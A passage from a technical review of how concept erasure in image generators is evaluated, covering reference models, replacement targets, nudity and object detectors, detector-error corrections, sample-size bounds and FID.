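| Birds | 11.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Cats | 15.8% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Deer | 16.8% | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| Dogs | 6.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Frogs | 9.3% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Horses | 8.6% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Ships | 10.3% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Trucks | 7.1% | 0.2% | 2.4% |

On average, retraining only halved the concept rate, while redaction cut it by almost 90%. Redaction also gave better FIDs (for example, 29.7 for deer, compared with 40.0 for retraining).

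The last column may overstate what a clean retraining would leak, because the baseline deleted training images that correlated with the forbidden set instead of dropping the whole category. The printed rule selects images with a cosine similarity of at most 0.25 to some forbidden image, which would normally pick out dissimilar images, so "similarity" may be a slip for "distance". If some airplanes survived the deletion, they account for part of the 6.2%. The count is also biased toward redaction, since the redacted models in the table were trained against the same classifier that did the counting. That bias is probably small, because a version of redaction that used only the labels of the training photographs, and never the classifier, left between 0.03% and 3.0%, still below retraining in every category.

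Retraining on filtered data has no effect when the model generates unwanted images that aren't in its training data. For example, GANs sometimes generate smooth but ambiguous pictures that look like several objects at once. In one test on CIFAR-10, no training photograph was ambiguous enough to fall in the redaction set, so filtering removed nothing and the "retrained" model was the original. Redaction reduced the share of ambiguous images only from 2.3% to 1.7%, though FID improved from 36.2 to 26.6.

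Training the original model further on data without the concept takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but the result is not a substitute for a model that never saw the concept. In *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024) pruned part of the network from Stable Diffusion 2.1, then trained the model further to recover its quality. Afterwards it could still draw the original's styles and concepts, even those absent from the further training data, especially when the training included imitating the original model.

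Many papers use a retrained model only to supply a benchmark score. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, erased airplanes from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and also trained a model on only the other nine categories. They expected the nine-category model's FID to be the best the unlearned model could achieve, but the unlearned model scored 9.08 against 9.46 (lower is better). They traced this to its images being individually more realistic but less varied as a set. FID measures distance from real photographs, so two models can have similar scores and still produce different images. Showing that an unlearned model behaves like a retrained one requires comparing their outputs with each other.

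### Unlearning and untraining

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the field has used "unlearning" for two tasks that require leaving different data out of the retrained model. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, and its reference is a model retrained without those examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, uses some examples of a concept to remove everything of the same kind, and its reference is a model retrained without any instance of the concept.

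Suppose a woman who wears glasses asks a company to remove her twelve photographs from its face generator, which is a case of untraining. A model retrained without them would draw glasses about as often as before, so the company's model should too. If the company instead wants the generator to stop drawing glasses, and collects a few hundred examples to work from, it should compare its model with one retrained without any photographs of glasses, including the thousands in the training data that it didn't collect.

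The same model can pass one test and fail the other. If the twelve photographs left no particular trace in the weights, the company can untrain them by doing nothing, whereas unlearning glasses would take a large change to the model. A membership inference attack tests whether a given image was in the training data, so it suits the woman's photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues consider it inappropriate for the removal of a concept, because an attack on the listed examples could fail even though the model could still generate the concept after learning it from others. They cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods worked when developers had found all the corrupted examples but failed catastrophically when they had found only some.

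The established definition of untraining also shows that a single retrained model is not quite enough. Retraining with a different random seed gives different weights, so the definition compares two distributions over models. For every set R of possible models,

Pr[retraining gives a model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearning gives a model in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two procedures exchanged. Small values of ε and δ mean that the procedures are almost indistinguishable. Nobody can check this for every R, but an evaluator can at least retrain twice. If two retrained face generators differ by one percentage point in their share of men, a one-point gap between the unlearned model and either of them is no evidence of failure. The second run doubles an already high cost.

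For concept removal, then, the appropriate retrained model is one trained without the whole concept. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that developers often cannot list every instance of a concept, and that a general capability such as edge detection may have no natural set of examples to leave out. Even with a complete list, a model that matches the retrained one can still produce the concept. In the bell-curve example, the deleted samples were all the forbidden samples there were, so untraining and unlearning coincide. The refitted curve satisfies both definitions perfectly, but 4.3% of its output is forbidden. Triantafillou and colleagues do note that methods that aim to prevent a concept's generation are usually evaluated on their outputs. Passing such a test does not require matching a retrained model.

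### Editing the concept out of each image

Moon and colleagues, who study erasing features from GANs and VAEs, object to any reference built by discarding whole images. A feature such as a fringe or a pair of glasses occupies a small part of a picture, but discarding every picture that contains it also removes faces, poses and backgrounds. They expect this loss to reduce quality and variety. Their ideal reference is the same picture without the feature.

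Pairs of photographs that differ in only one feature hardly exist, so they construct the pairs from the generator itself. A GAN or VAE builds each image from a list of random numbers called a latent code, and similar codes give similar images. The method has four steps:

1. A person or a classifier marks which of several hundred or several thousand generated images show the feature.
2. The average code of the unmarked images is subtracted from the average code of the marked ones, which gives a direction in the space of codes that stands for the feature.
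3. For each new random code, a threshold on its position along this direction decides whether its image would show the feature.
4. If not, the new generator learns to reproduce the original's image. If so, the method moves the code back to the threshold, and the new generator learns to produce the image that the original makes from the moved code.

The experiment used models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and a classifier to count how many of 10,000 images from each model had the feature. The models included ProgGAN, a GAN, and VDVAE, a VAE.

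| Model and feature | Original | Edited out | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgGAN, bangs | 6.74% | 0.42% | 0.49% |
| ProgGAN, beards | 3.02% | 1.01% | 0.98% |
| VDVAE, bangs | 3.36% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| VDVAE, beards | 7.22% | 2.41% | 1.09% |

The edited model closely matches the retrained model in three rows, but in the fourth it leaves more than twice as many beards as the retrained model does. Editing took about ten minutes on four graphics processors, while training the comparison ProgGAN took about three days on eight.

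It is unclear whether the comparison models were trained from scratch without the feature, as the main text describes, or made by training the original model further, as the appendix describes. The difference matters because of what Shirkavand and colleagues found about further training. Some of the bangs and beards in the last column could be left over from the original model, and others could be classifier errors.

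Editing often changes more than the target. Thirteen graduate students each erased glasses from a StyleGAN with this method, then compared ten pairs of images made from the same codes before and after. On average they judged that only the glasses had changed in 45% of pairs, that one or two other features had also changed in 43%, and that more than two had in 12%. Moon and colleagues attribute the other changes to age. People with glasses in the training photographs tend to be older, so the direction for glasses also partly captures age, and removing the glasses can make the person look younger. Images produced this way therefore only approximate a reference in which nothing but the target has changed.

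Heng and Soh add that the method assumes a generator whose codes separate concepts. In a model that takes a prompt or a category label, the same code can produce an airplane or a ship depending on the label, so there may be no direction in the codes that corresponds to "airplane". An evaluator would need a different editing tool for such models.

Even with perfect tools, filtering and editing preserve different properties of the original images. Filtering preserves the relative odds of the permitted images, so there are still 43 men without glasses for every 47 women without them. Editing changes that ratio to 50 men for every 50 women because it preserves the share of men among all faces. A model that has stopped drawing glasses can't preserve both, because all its faces are faces without glasses, so the two ratios must be equal.

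For glasses the gap is only 2.2 percentage points, but it can be much larger. Moon and colleagues' StyleGAN drew beards on about 22% of faces. If half its faces were men and only men had beards, filtering would reduce the share of men from 50% to 36%, while editing would leave it at 50%, with every man clean-shaven. Measured against the filtered target, the perfectly edited model would have a KL divergence of 0.04. A model that kept the target's proportions but still drew beards on 4% of faces would have the same KL divergence, so an evaluator with only this number could not tell a reasonable design choice from a failure to erase.

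The better reference depends on why the developer wants the concept gone. If the whole image is objectionable, as with sexual abuse material, filtering is the right reference. For an incidental feature such as a beard, editing is better because the people who have it should still appear as often. Retraining is better if the objection is to the training data itself. None of the three is a natural choice when a user asks for the erased concept by name, because the developer has decided to refuse that request.

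### Replacement concepts

For those prompts, developers usually name something else to draw. An influential version is Concept Ablation, which Kumari and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let c be the concept to erase, such as "Grumpy Cat", and c′ its replacement, such as "cat". As Shirkavand and colleagues set it out, training minimises

KL( original's images for c′ ‖ unlearned model's images for c ).

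This is zero when the unlearned model responds to "Grumpy Cat" exactly as the original responds to "cat".

At each denoising step, a diffusion model samples a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the model's noise prediction. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance σ² is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Training therefore only has to reduce the squared difference between the original model's noise prediction for c′ and the new model's for c.

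Shirkavand and colleagues' second condition is that the two models' outputs should barely differ on unrelated prompts. They observe that existing methods typically do not enforce this. Developers start from the original weights and assume that the model's other behavior will not change, so an evaluator has to check whether it has.

A model can match its replacement target perfectly and still fail to block the erased concept. Suppose a developer replaces "a librarian with thick glasses" with "a librarian", and the original model gives glasses to 30% of ordinary librarians. A model that met its objective exactly would then show glasses in 30% of its images for the prompt that specifies them. The developer can fix this by also filtering the replacement, using the original model's images for "a librarian" but discarding those that show glasses. This takes about 1.4 attempts per accepted image,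 compared with 100 when filtering images from the original prompt.

KL is one of many ways to measure the gap to a replacement. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, first released in 2025, extend the objective to a whole family of measures:

D_f(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q(x) · f( P(x)/Q(x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u · ln u gives KL. They point out that the ideal model is the same whichever f the developer picks, so this choice does not change the reference. It changes how training approaches it. Compared with the usual squared-error training, their version based on the Hellinger distance multiplies each correction by e^(−error), which damps the response to large errors. Their version based on the chi-squared divergence multiplies it by e^(error), which amplifies the response.

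In practice, training stops short of the ideal, and squared-error and Hellinger training then give different results. When used to erase Grumpy Cat from Stable Diffusion 1.4, squared-error training reduced a CLIP-based accuracy for the cat from 1.00 to 0.53, while Hellinger training reduced it only to 0.70. Accuracy for Snoopy, which both should have left unchanged, fell to 0.70 with squared error but only to 0.97 with Hellinger. Both used the same replacement, but squared error was better at erasing the cat and Hellinger was better at preserving Snoopy.

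Novello and colleagues report no agreement on what should replace an erased concept. The options they list are an empty prompt, a broader category, a closely related concept and an unrelated one. A related concept keeps the picture relevant to the prompt, but further training seems to bring the erased concept back more easily. An unrelated concept resists this better, but gives users pictures that have little to do with what they typed.

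Heng and Soh let the user choose the substitute images for an erased concept. They prove that training a model on these substitutes cannot make the concept's real images more likely, and that under ideal fitting the average log-likelihood of the real images falls by the KL divergence between them and the substitutes. Substitutes that differ more from the real images therefore erase more, which favours random noise. If the substitute is noise, a ten-digit classifier should give an erased zero a probability of about 10%, not 0%, because noise resembles no digit in particular. In their experiment the average probability fell from 97% to 5.8%.

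For celebrities, Heng and Soh chose more useful substitutes, replacing Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man" and, to show that any substitute would do, with a clown. They then generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts that named him and ran a celebrity detector. Among images with a face, the average probability that it was his fell from 0.61 to 0.08 with the middle-aged man as the replacement. The method of Gandikota and colleagues did better, at 0.02, but 35% of its images contained no face, compared with 6% for Heng and Soh's method and 10% for the original model. An image without a face is a success if the only aim is to avoid Brad Pitt but a failure if the aim is to draw an ordinary man, so the ranking of the two methods could reverse under the second aim.

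### Prompts that name the concept

This disagreement matters little on most prompts. If a share m of the original model's images contain the concept, and each reference changes only those images, then any two of filtering, editing and replacement differ by at most m in total variation. That limit is a tenth of a percentage point for a prompt where one image in a thousand shows glasses, but the references can barely overlap when a prompt asks for glasses and nearly every image includes them.

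Liu and colleagues collected the possible answers to such prompts. For "a red apple on the table", with apples as the erased concept, their candidates are the following.

| Candidate output | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | The same table, with the apple gone or changed into something else | Many different images qualify |
| Default image | A plain black picture | Loses the table as well |
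| Prompt without the concept | Whatever the original draws for a table | May contain an apple anyway |
| Another concept in its place | A pear on a table | The rest of the scene may change |
| Any unrelated image | A mountain | Ignores the request |

They prefer the minimal edit, which they consider the only candidate that fully meets their requirements for forgetting and preservation. In their guidelines, the expected output varies with the concept. For a Van Gogh painting of a man in a wheat field, they expect the same scene, either realistic or in another artist's style. For "blue oceans", where the concept fills the frame, a minimal edit would leave nothing, so they expect a solid colour or random noise. For the apple, though, they would treat a blank picture as a trivial solution.

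They admit that the goal is not unique and is partly a matter of opinion, and their benchmark does not use minimal edits as its reference for image quality. For styles and nudity, it calculates the FID between the unlearned model's images for the full prompt and the original model's images for the prompt without the concept. A model that made perfect minimal edits might not get the best score, because the original model generates a different scene when the prompt changes.

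A developer can still make these prompts testable by stating the intended output in advance. For example, the developer could specify that the output should contain no apple and otherwise resemble the original model's apple-free pictures of a table. An evaluator can then sample images that fit this description and measure the model's outputs against them. This tests whether the model does what its developer intended, but not whether the intended output is the correct answer to the prompt.

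## Detecting the concept and counting how often it appears

To count forbidden images, an evaluator must first turn the definition of Ω into a yes-or-no question that can be answered for every image. For glasses, the question might be "Is anyone in this image wearing glasses, including sunglasses and glasses pushed up onto the head?" This wording excludes a glasses case on a table but doesn't settle whether ski goggles count, so it needs another sentence that does. Once two people who apply the question to the same images nearly always agree, the evaluator can choose a detector to answer it for thousands of images.

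### Choosing a detector

An attribute classifier is a network trained on labelled pictures to recognise a fixed list of things. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same picture. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of 206 concepts, uses a different classifier for almost every kind of concept: one for 79 everyday objects, one for the faces of 2,300 celebrities, one for 129 artistic styles and one for 30 brand logos. The main weakness of a classifier is that it can only find what is on its list.

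Classifier counts can also be unreliable when the images are ruined. In *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025) erased the digit 1 from a diffusion model that draws handwritten digits. After five rounds of unlearning, their classifier found no 1s, but FID had risen from 14 after the first round to 219, so many of the images were probably not recognizable as digits. When they ran Heng and Soh's method without the retained data it normally uses, FID was even worse, at 301, yet the count of 1s fell by only 15%. If the classifier had to assign every image to one of the ten digits, as digit classifiers usually do, it may have labeled some of the ruined images as 1s.

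CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, needs no preset list of concepts and no extra training. The evaluator writes a description, picks a threshold and counts every image that scores above it. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses CLIP to decide whether erased objects still appear. The threshold is hard to choose because scores depend on everything in the description. Panda and colleagues scored images against their full prompts. A barn "in the style of van Gogh" scored 0.36 before unlearning and 0.26 afterwards, while a car going downhill scored only 0.27 before cars were erased. A threshold low enough to count the car would barely exclude the barn that had supposedly lost its style. The barn itself probably accounts for some of that 0.26, so the description should name only the concept. Each concept also needs its own threshold, set on labelled images.

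A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. The evaluator can include the concept's whole definition in the question, including the part about sunglasses. George and colleagues asked one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, yes-or-no questions. They consider these models substantially more reliable than fixed classifiers, which perform poorly on celebrities and artistic styles. However, vision-language models are slower, and a small change in the question's wording may change their answers.

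Human raters are the standard for checking all the other detection methods. They can apply a definition with judgement and notice things nobody thought to ask about. They are also slow and expensive, they disagree, and some material distresses them. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 50 volunteers the results of four methods for removing nudity, in 50 cases, and asked which was best. The volunteers were all over 18 and consented after a warning about the images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.462, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

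That agreement is only moderate, but the volunteers had to weigh how well each method removed the nudity against how well it kept the rest of the picture. People might agree more if they only had to say whether an image shows nudity. For counting, an evaluator should ask only that question, have two people label each image separately, and bring in a third when the two disagree.

### Why a detector needs checking on the unlearned model's images

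Developers usually test detectors on photographs or on ordinary generated images. Wei and colleagues checked whether detectors that do well on those images also do well on images from unlearned models. They erased four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using each of three methods (MACE, UCE and ESD). They then hand-labelled the everyday objects in 50 images for each pairing of object and method, and in 50 images per object from the original model.

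The three detectors were ML-Decoder, the benchmark's object classifier; CLIP with a threshold of 0.265; and ShareGPT4V, a vision-language model that writes long captions.

| Images from | ML-Decoder | ShareGPT4V | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| After MACE | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| After UCE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| After ESD | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The captioning model made no errors on the original model's images, so someone who tested the detectors only on those images would have chosen it, but it was the worst of the three on the rest.

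Wei and colleagues call these figures accuracies, but each is a Jaccard index, the number of labels that the detector and the person share divided by the number that either used. Suppose the person labels a sofa and a potted plant in an image from a model without cats, and the detector lists only the sofa. The detector scores 0.5, even though it correctly reports no cat. The drop from 0.97 to 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that ML-Decoder was wrong about the erased object in a third of the images.

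The comparison also changes the prompts along with the model. The original model's images all came from prompts that named the object, while the unlearned models also received prompts that only described it. Descriptions may produce stranger or busier scenes, which would be harder to label whichever model made them, so unlearning may explain only part of the drop.

The fixed classifier did best on the unlearned models' images, which seems to contradict George and colleagues' preference for vision-language models, but the tasks differ. Writing a caption that happens to mention every object is harder than answering one question about one object, and ML-Decoder was built to recognise everyday objects. Vision-language models could well do better than the classifier at detecting a celebrity or a painter's style.

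An evaluator needs two numbers that are simpler than a Jaccard index. The catch rate is the share of images showing the concept that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other images that it flags. Wei and colleagues' check suggests measuring both on images from the unlearned model. Few of those images should show the concept if unlearning worked, so the false-alarm rate is easy to measure but the catch rate is harder. The original model can supply plenty of images that show the concept, but the concept may be fainter or partly hidden where it survives unlearning, so a catch rate measured on the original model's images is probably too high.

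### Nudity detectors

Nudity is one of the most common concepts to erase, and researchers usually detect it with NudeNet, a network that finds exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Evaluators choose which parts count and the minimum confidence score, and published choices vary a great deal. *Beyond Text Prompts* counts nine body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies, at a confidence of 0.6. Kim and colleagues count only female breasts, genitalia and the anus, at 0.7. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 to offset false alarms, and *VisualErase* (2026) reports NudeNet results at 0.45.

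The list of parts can decide which method looks better. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down NudeNet's finds by body part on a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Of the base model's 1,042 finds, 485 are armpits. The table below sets the full total against the total for Kim and colleagues' shorter list. (The numbers count body parts, so one image can add several.)

| Model | All nine body parts | Breasts (female), genitalia and anus only |
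|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,042 | 286 |
| SLD-medium | 744 | 186 |
| UCE | 646 | 326 |
| The paper's new method | 182 | 36 |

UCE has 38% fewer detections than the base model and beats SLD-medium when the full list is used, but it has more detections than the base model when the shorter list is used. The new method performs well on both lists.

Even with the list settled, NudeNet and newer detectors disagree widely about the same images. *TEA* (2026) reports results from both NudeNet and LlavaGuard, a vision-language safety model, on images that FLUX.1-dev generated from prompts designed to elicit explicit content. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. If LlavaGuard was right, NudeNet wrongly flagged at least 64% of the harmless images. The false alarms that *TEA* shows are images of clothed people in which NudeNet flagged upper chests, midriffs and shoulders.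 *TEA* suggests that FLUX's more realistic skin may trigger the detector, but keeps NudeNet for its main results to allow comparison with earlier work.

Kim and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged 29.7% of images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, while ImageGuard, the vision-language detector they prefer, flagged 51%. So an evaluator can't assume that NudeNet always overcounts. Whether it overcounts or undercounts seems to depend on the generator, the prompts, the list of body parts and the threshold.

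The choice of detector also affected how the six methods ranked at removing nudity. ImageGuard still flagged 6.3% of RECE's images and 8% of ESD's, which put RECE second. NudeNet flagged 4.7% of RECE's images and 3% of ESD's, which put RECE fifth and ESD second.

Some of this disagreement is a matter of definition. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* points out that two detectors may draw the line at different degrees of severity. If the evaluator hasn't decided whether a bare midriff belongs to Ω, neither detector is wrong about it. But Liu and colleagues also found plain errors. They tested a nudity detector on a curated set of images in which the nudity was easy to see, and it scored between 68% and 73.3%, even though finding a single nude element in an image was enough to count as correct.

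To avoid false alarms, *VisualErase* uses a stricter rule that counts only recognisable explicit anatomy. Its thresholds were set using 83 hand-labelled images, on which the rule caught 15 of 19 true cases and raised no false alarms among the other 64. On one set of 118 test images, NudeNet flagged 36 and the stricter rule flagged none. *VisualErase* deliberately favours few false alarms over few misses, which makes sense for showing that an attack worked. This is riskier for certifying that a model is clean, since the rule missed about a fifth of the true cases even in the images used to set its thresholds.

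### How misses contaminate the filtered reference

Images that the detector misses stay in the filtered reference, and they matter far more when the concept is common. Take a glasses detector with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, slightly better than the one in earlier examples. Write c for the catch rate, f for the false-alarm rate and m for the original model's concept rate. Among the images that pass the filter, the share that still show the concept is

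(1 − c)·m / [ (1 − c)·m + (1 − f)·(1 − m) ].

When m is 10%, the share of filtered reference images that still show the concept is about 1.1%, as with the earlier detector. When m is 99%, as for a prompt that asks for glasses, the share is 0.099/0.1089, or about 91%. Nearly all the "clean" reference images for that prompt would show glasses, because the images with glasses that the detector misses far outnumber the images without them. A model that matched this reference would have unlearned almost nothing, and one that did what the developer wanted would appear to fail badly.

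Reducing contamination to 1% at m = 99% would require a detector that missed only about one case in 10,000. Manual review is more realistic. To collect 100 clean images for this prompt, an evaluator would generate about 10,100 images, and the detector would pass about 1,100. A person could look through those in an afternoon and keep the 100 without glasses.

The problem gets worse when the same classifier is used both to count unwanted images and to remove them from the reference set for FID, as Panda and colleagues do. Any kind of unwanted image that the classifier misses stays in the reference set and is not counted in the model's output, so a model that still generates that kind of image scores well on both measures.

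### Concept rate, PUL and unlearning accuracy

The simplest result to report is the concept rate, along with the list of prompts if the model takes prompts. Papers that use prompts chosen to elicit the concept often call this rate the attack success rate.

The percentage of unlearning (PUL) compares two models instead. Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt then Unlearn*, define it as

PUL = (N_original − N_unlearned) / N_original × 100,

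where N is how many images show the concept in equally large samples from the two models. They use 15,000 images from each, and Panda and colleagues use 5,000.

Unlearning accuracy is the share of images in which the detector does not find the concept, so it equals 100% minus the concept rate on the same images. George and colleagues calculate it on prompts for the erased concept. Wei and colleagues use the same idea but call it erasing ability.

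PUL and unlearning accuracy each leave out something important, as four made-up cases show.

| Concept rate before | Concept rate after | PUL | Unlearning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 90% | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

PUL leaves out the starting rate, so the first two models have the same PUL even though one still shows the concept in nine images out of a hundred and the other in one. Unlearning accuracy depends only on the final rate, so the last model scores 99% although nobody changed it. This happens with real models too. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an erasing ability of 57% for brand logos with nothing erased, because it often fails to draw the logo named in the prompt. Reporting the concept rate before and after unlearning, with the number of images, avoids both problems and lets readers calculate the other two measures.

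False alarms also limit how high PUL can go. With the glasses detector above, the original model's observed rate is 9.9%, made up of 9% from real glasses and 0.9% from false alarms. A perfectly unlearned model would still have an observed rate of 1%, so its PUL would be (9.9 − 1)/9.9, or 90%. For a concept that appears in 1% of the original model's images, the observed rate would be 1.89% before unlearning and 1% after, so perfect unlearning would give a PUL of only 47%.

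Tiwary and colleagues' results may show this ceiling. They trained GANs from scratch on animal faces, leaving out one of three groups each time. Relative to the original GAN, the retrained models had a PUL of 93% for cats, 89% for wildlife and 86% for dogs. If a third of the original GAN's images were dogs, the classifier still labeled about 4.7% of images from the GAN trained without dogs as dogs. The wildlife group includes foxes and wolves, which the classifier may plausibly have mistaken for dogs. The retrained GAN may also have produced some convincing dogs, and PUL can't distinguish between these explanations.

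### Correcting the count for detector errors

If p is the true concept rate, the detector correctly flags a share c of the images that show the concept and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The observed rate r is therefore

r = c·p + f·(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (c − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With c = 90% and f = 1%, an observed rate of 1.2% gives an estimated true rate of 0.2/89, or about 0.2%, so most of the flagged images are false alarms. If the observed rate is below f, the formula gives a negative number, and the best estimate is zero.

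Applying the correction to both models gives a corrected PUL of (r_original − r_unlearned)/(r_original − f). The catch rate cancels out, so misses don't bias PUL as long as the detector misses the same share of the concept's appearances before and after unlearning. If the concept is harder to detect where it still appears after unlearning, the corrected PUL is still too high.

When the concept is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate f. An observed rate of 1.2% would mean a true rate of about 0.8% if f were 0.5%, and zero if f were 1.2%. Suppose the 1% figure for f came from ten false alarms in 1,000 clean images, and the observed 1.2% from 120 flagged images in 10,000. Allowing for chance in both samples, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the smaller sample of clean images. To certify a low concept rate,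 an evaluator needs about as many hand-checked clean images as test images.

Checking the detector's decisions directly often takes less work. If people look at the 120 flagged images and find that 20 really show glasses, the concept rate in the sample is at least 0.2%, whatever the value of f. If they also check 1,000 images chosen at random from the 9,880 that the detector passed and find no glasses, the rate among passed images is probably below 0.3%, which puts the total below about 0.5%. This method uses images from the unlearned model itself, so it doesn't matter whether the detector behaved differently on the original model's images.

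### How many images to generate

The 0.3% in that example comes from a rule for samples in which no image contains the concept. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent images is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. A model with a higher rate would produce at least one case in n images more than 95% of the time.

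The upper bound on the concept rate is 0.03% with no detections in 10,000 images and 1.9% with none in 160. George and colleagues generate about 10,000 images per model, but these cover some 60 concepts, with 20 prompts per concept and eight images per prompt, so only 160 images test any one concept. They report an unlearning accuracy of 0.99 for Pikachu, which means one or two of the 160 images showed Pikachu. With two, the upper bound is about 4%.

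Kim and colleagues' nudity rates are all multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests 300 images per method. If so, NudeNet's ranking of ESD above RECE is based on nine flagged images against fourteen, and new random seeds could easily reverse it.

These bounds apply only to the rate of detected cases. Since the detector catches only a share c of true cases, the bound on the true rate is about 3/(c·n). *VisualErase* reports no detected cases in 118 images, which gives a bound of 2.5% on the detected rate and 3.2% on the true rate, assuming the measured catch rate of 15 in 19 is accurate. With only 19 examples, however, the actual catch rate could be as low as about 54%, which would raise the bound on the true rate to 4.7%.

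Verifying a strict limit on leaks takes a very large sample. To show that the leak rate is below one in 100,000, as a developer might require for the worst material, an evaluator would need 300,000 images without a single case. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them, and someone would have to check each one.

The rule also assumes that the images are independent. Images from a GAN that takes no prompts are independent if each starts from fresh random numbers. Eight images from one prompt are not an independent sample of the model's behavior across prompts, because the shared prompt makes the concept more or less likely to appear in all eight.

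If a model always draws glasses for 5% of prompts and never for the others, an evaluator who tries 20 random prompts with eight images each has a 36% chance of seeing no glasses in all 160 images. With 160 different prompts and one image each, that chance falls to about 0.03%. In the first design, the extra images per prompt add no information, so the effective sample size is 20 and the upper bound on the rate of glasses is about 15%.

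Real prompts are less extreme. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ between images from the same prompt, and divide the number of images by 1 + (k − 1)·ρ, where k is the number of images per prompt. If ρ is 0.5 and k is 8, then 160 images count as about 36 independent images, and the bound is about 8%. For a fixed number of images, using more prompts is better than using more images per prompt for estimating an average rate across prompts. An evaluator who wants to certify a particular prompt needs many images from that prompt. In either case, the bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample, not to indirect or adversarial ones.

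### Using different detectors for training and scoring

Many unlearning methods use a detector during training, and reusing it for the final count is convenient. Tiwary and colleagues train a classifier to stand in for a human user. It sorts 1,000 generated images into wanted and unwanted, and the method learns from that sorting. They then use the same classifier to calculate PUL.

Suppose such a classifier recognises nine in ten pairs of glasses but never rimless ones. The training images it marks as acceptable include faces with rimless glasses, so the method learns to keep them. If training succeeds completely, the classifier finds no glasses and the measured PUL is 100%, but the true concept rate is about 1.1%, the same as in the contaminated reference, and the true PUL is about 89%. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the problem, because the classifier would still miss rimless glasses.

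Training a generator to lower a detector's score can also create new misses, because some adjustments remove the concept while others only change the details the detector relies on. Both lower the score, so telling them apart requires another detector or a person.

George and colleagues use CLIP scores for training and a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, to count how often the concept appears. They acknowledge that their method needs a reliable measure of the concept, and suggest groups of vision-language models or purpose-built classifiers for ambiguous or composite concepts. A second detector helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Many vision-language models include an image network trained in much the same way as CLIP and may share its mistakes, so an evaluator should still have people check a sample of the images.

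Kim and colleagues use ImageGuard both to screen training images and to score the results. They screened 1,100 generated nude images with it and dropped the 27 in which it found no nudity. Their method would therefore get no training on images of this kind, and its main score would miss them too. However, their final model cut the share of flagged images by 95% when measured with ImageGuard and by 96% when measured with NudeNet, which was not used in the screening, so the reuse seems to have done little harm for nudity. For Van Gogh's style, they used one classifier for both screening and scoring, so there is no such check.

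### When nobody may lawfully generate the images

Most evaluators cannot lawfully generate images to test for child sexual abuse material, however few. Suriyakumar and colleagues instead study the model's internal activations, which can indicate whether the model still represents the concept but not how often the concept appears in its outputs. An evaluator who uses this method should report the concept rate as unmeasured, not zero.

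Testing the method on a different, lawful concept can provide some further evidence. The developer erases that concept from the same model by the same method, and the evaluator counts how often it still appears. This tests the method under realistic conditions, but it can't show that the method worked equally well on the concept the developer needs to erase, which may be rarer in the training data or more closely tied to concepts the model has to keep.

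The remaining option is to leave the test to someone legally authorised to run it. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this material. The proposal covers only designated bodies, not research in general. Before testing in the UK, an evaluator needs legal advice on which provisions are in force and explicit authorisation for its organisation.

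## Measuring the distance to the target distribution

Counting forbidden images tests only whether the model blocks the concept. To check whether the permitted images follow the filtered target, an evaluator has to compare a large set of images from the unlearned model with a large set from a reference. Comparing individual images would not work, because even two identical models would almost never produce the same one. The usual methods use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what it contains, and then compare how the features are distributed in the two sets.

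### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID takes its features from Inception-V3, a network that recognises objects in photographs and represents each picture with 2,048 numbers. In the notation of *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), the formula is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) ),

where r stands for the reference images and g for the generated ones.

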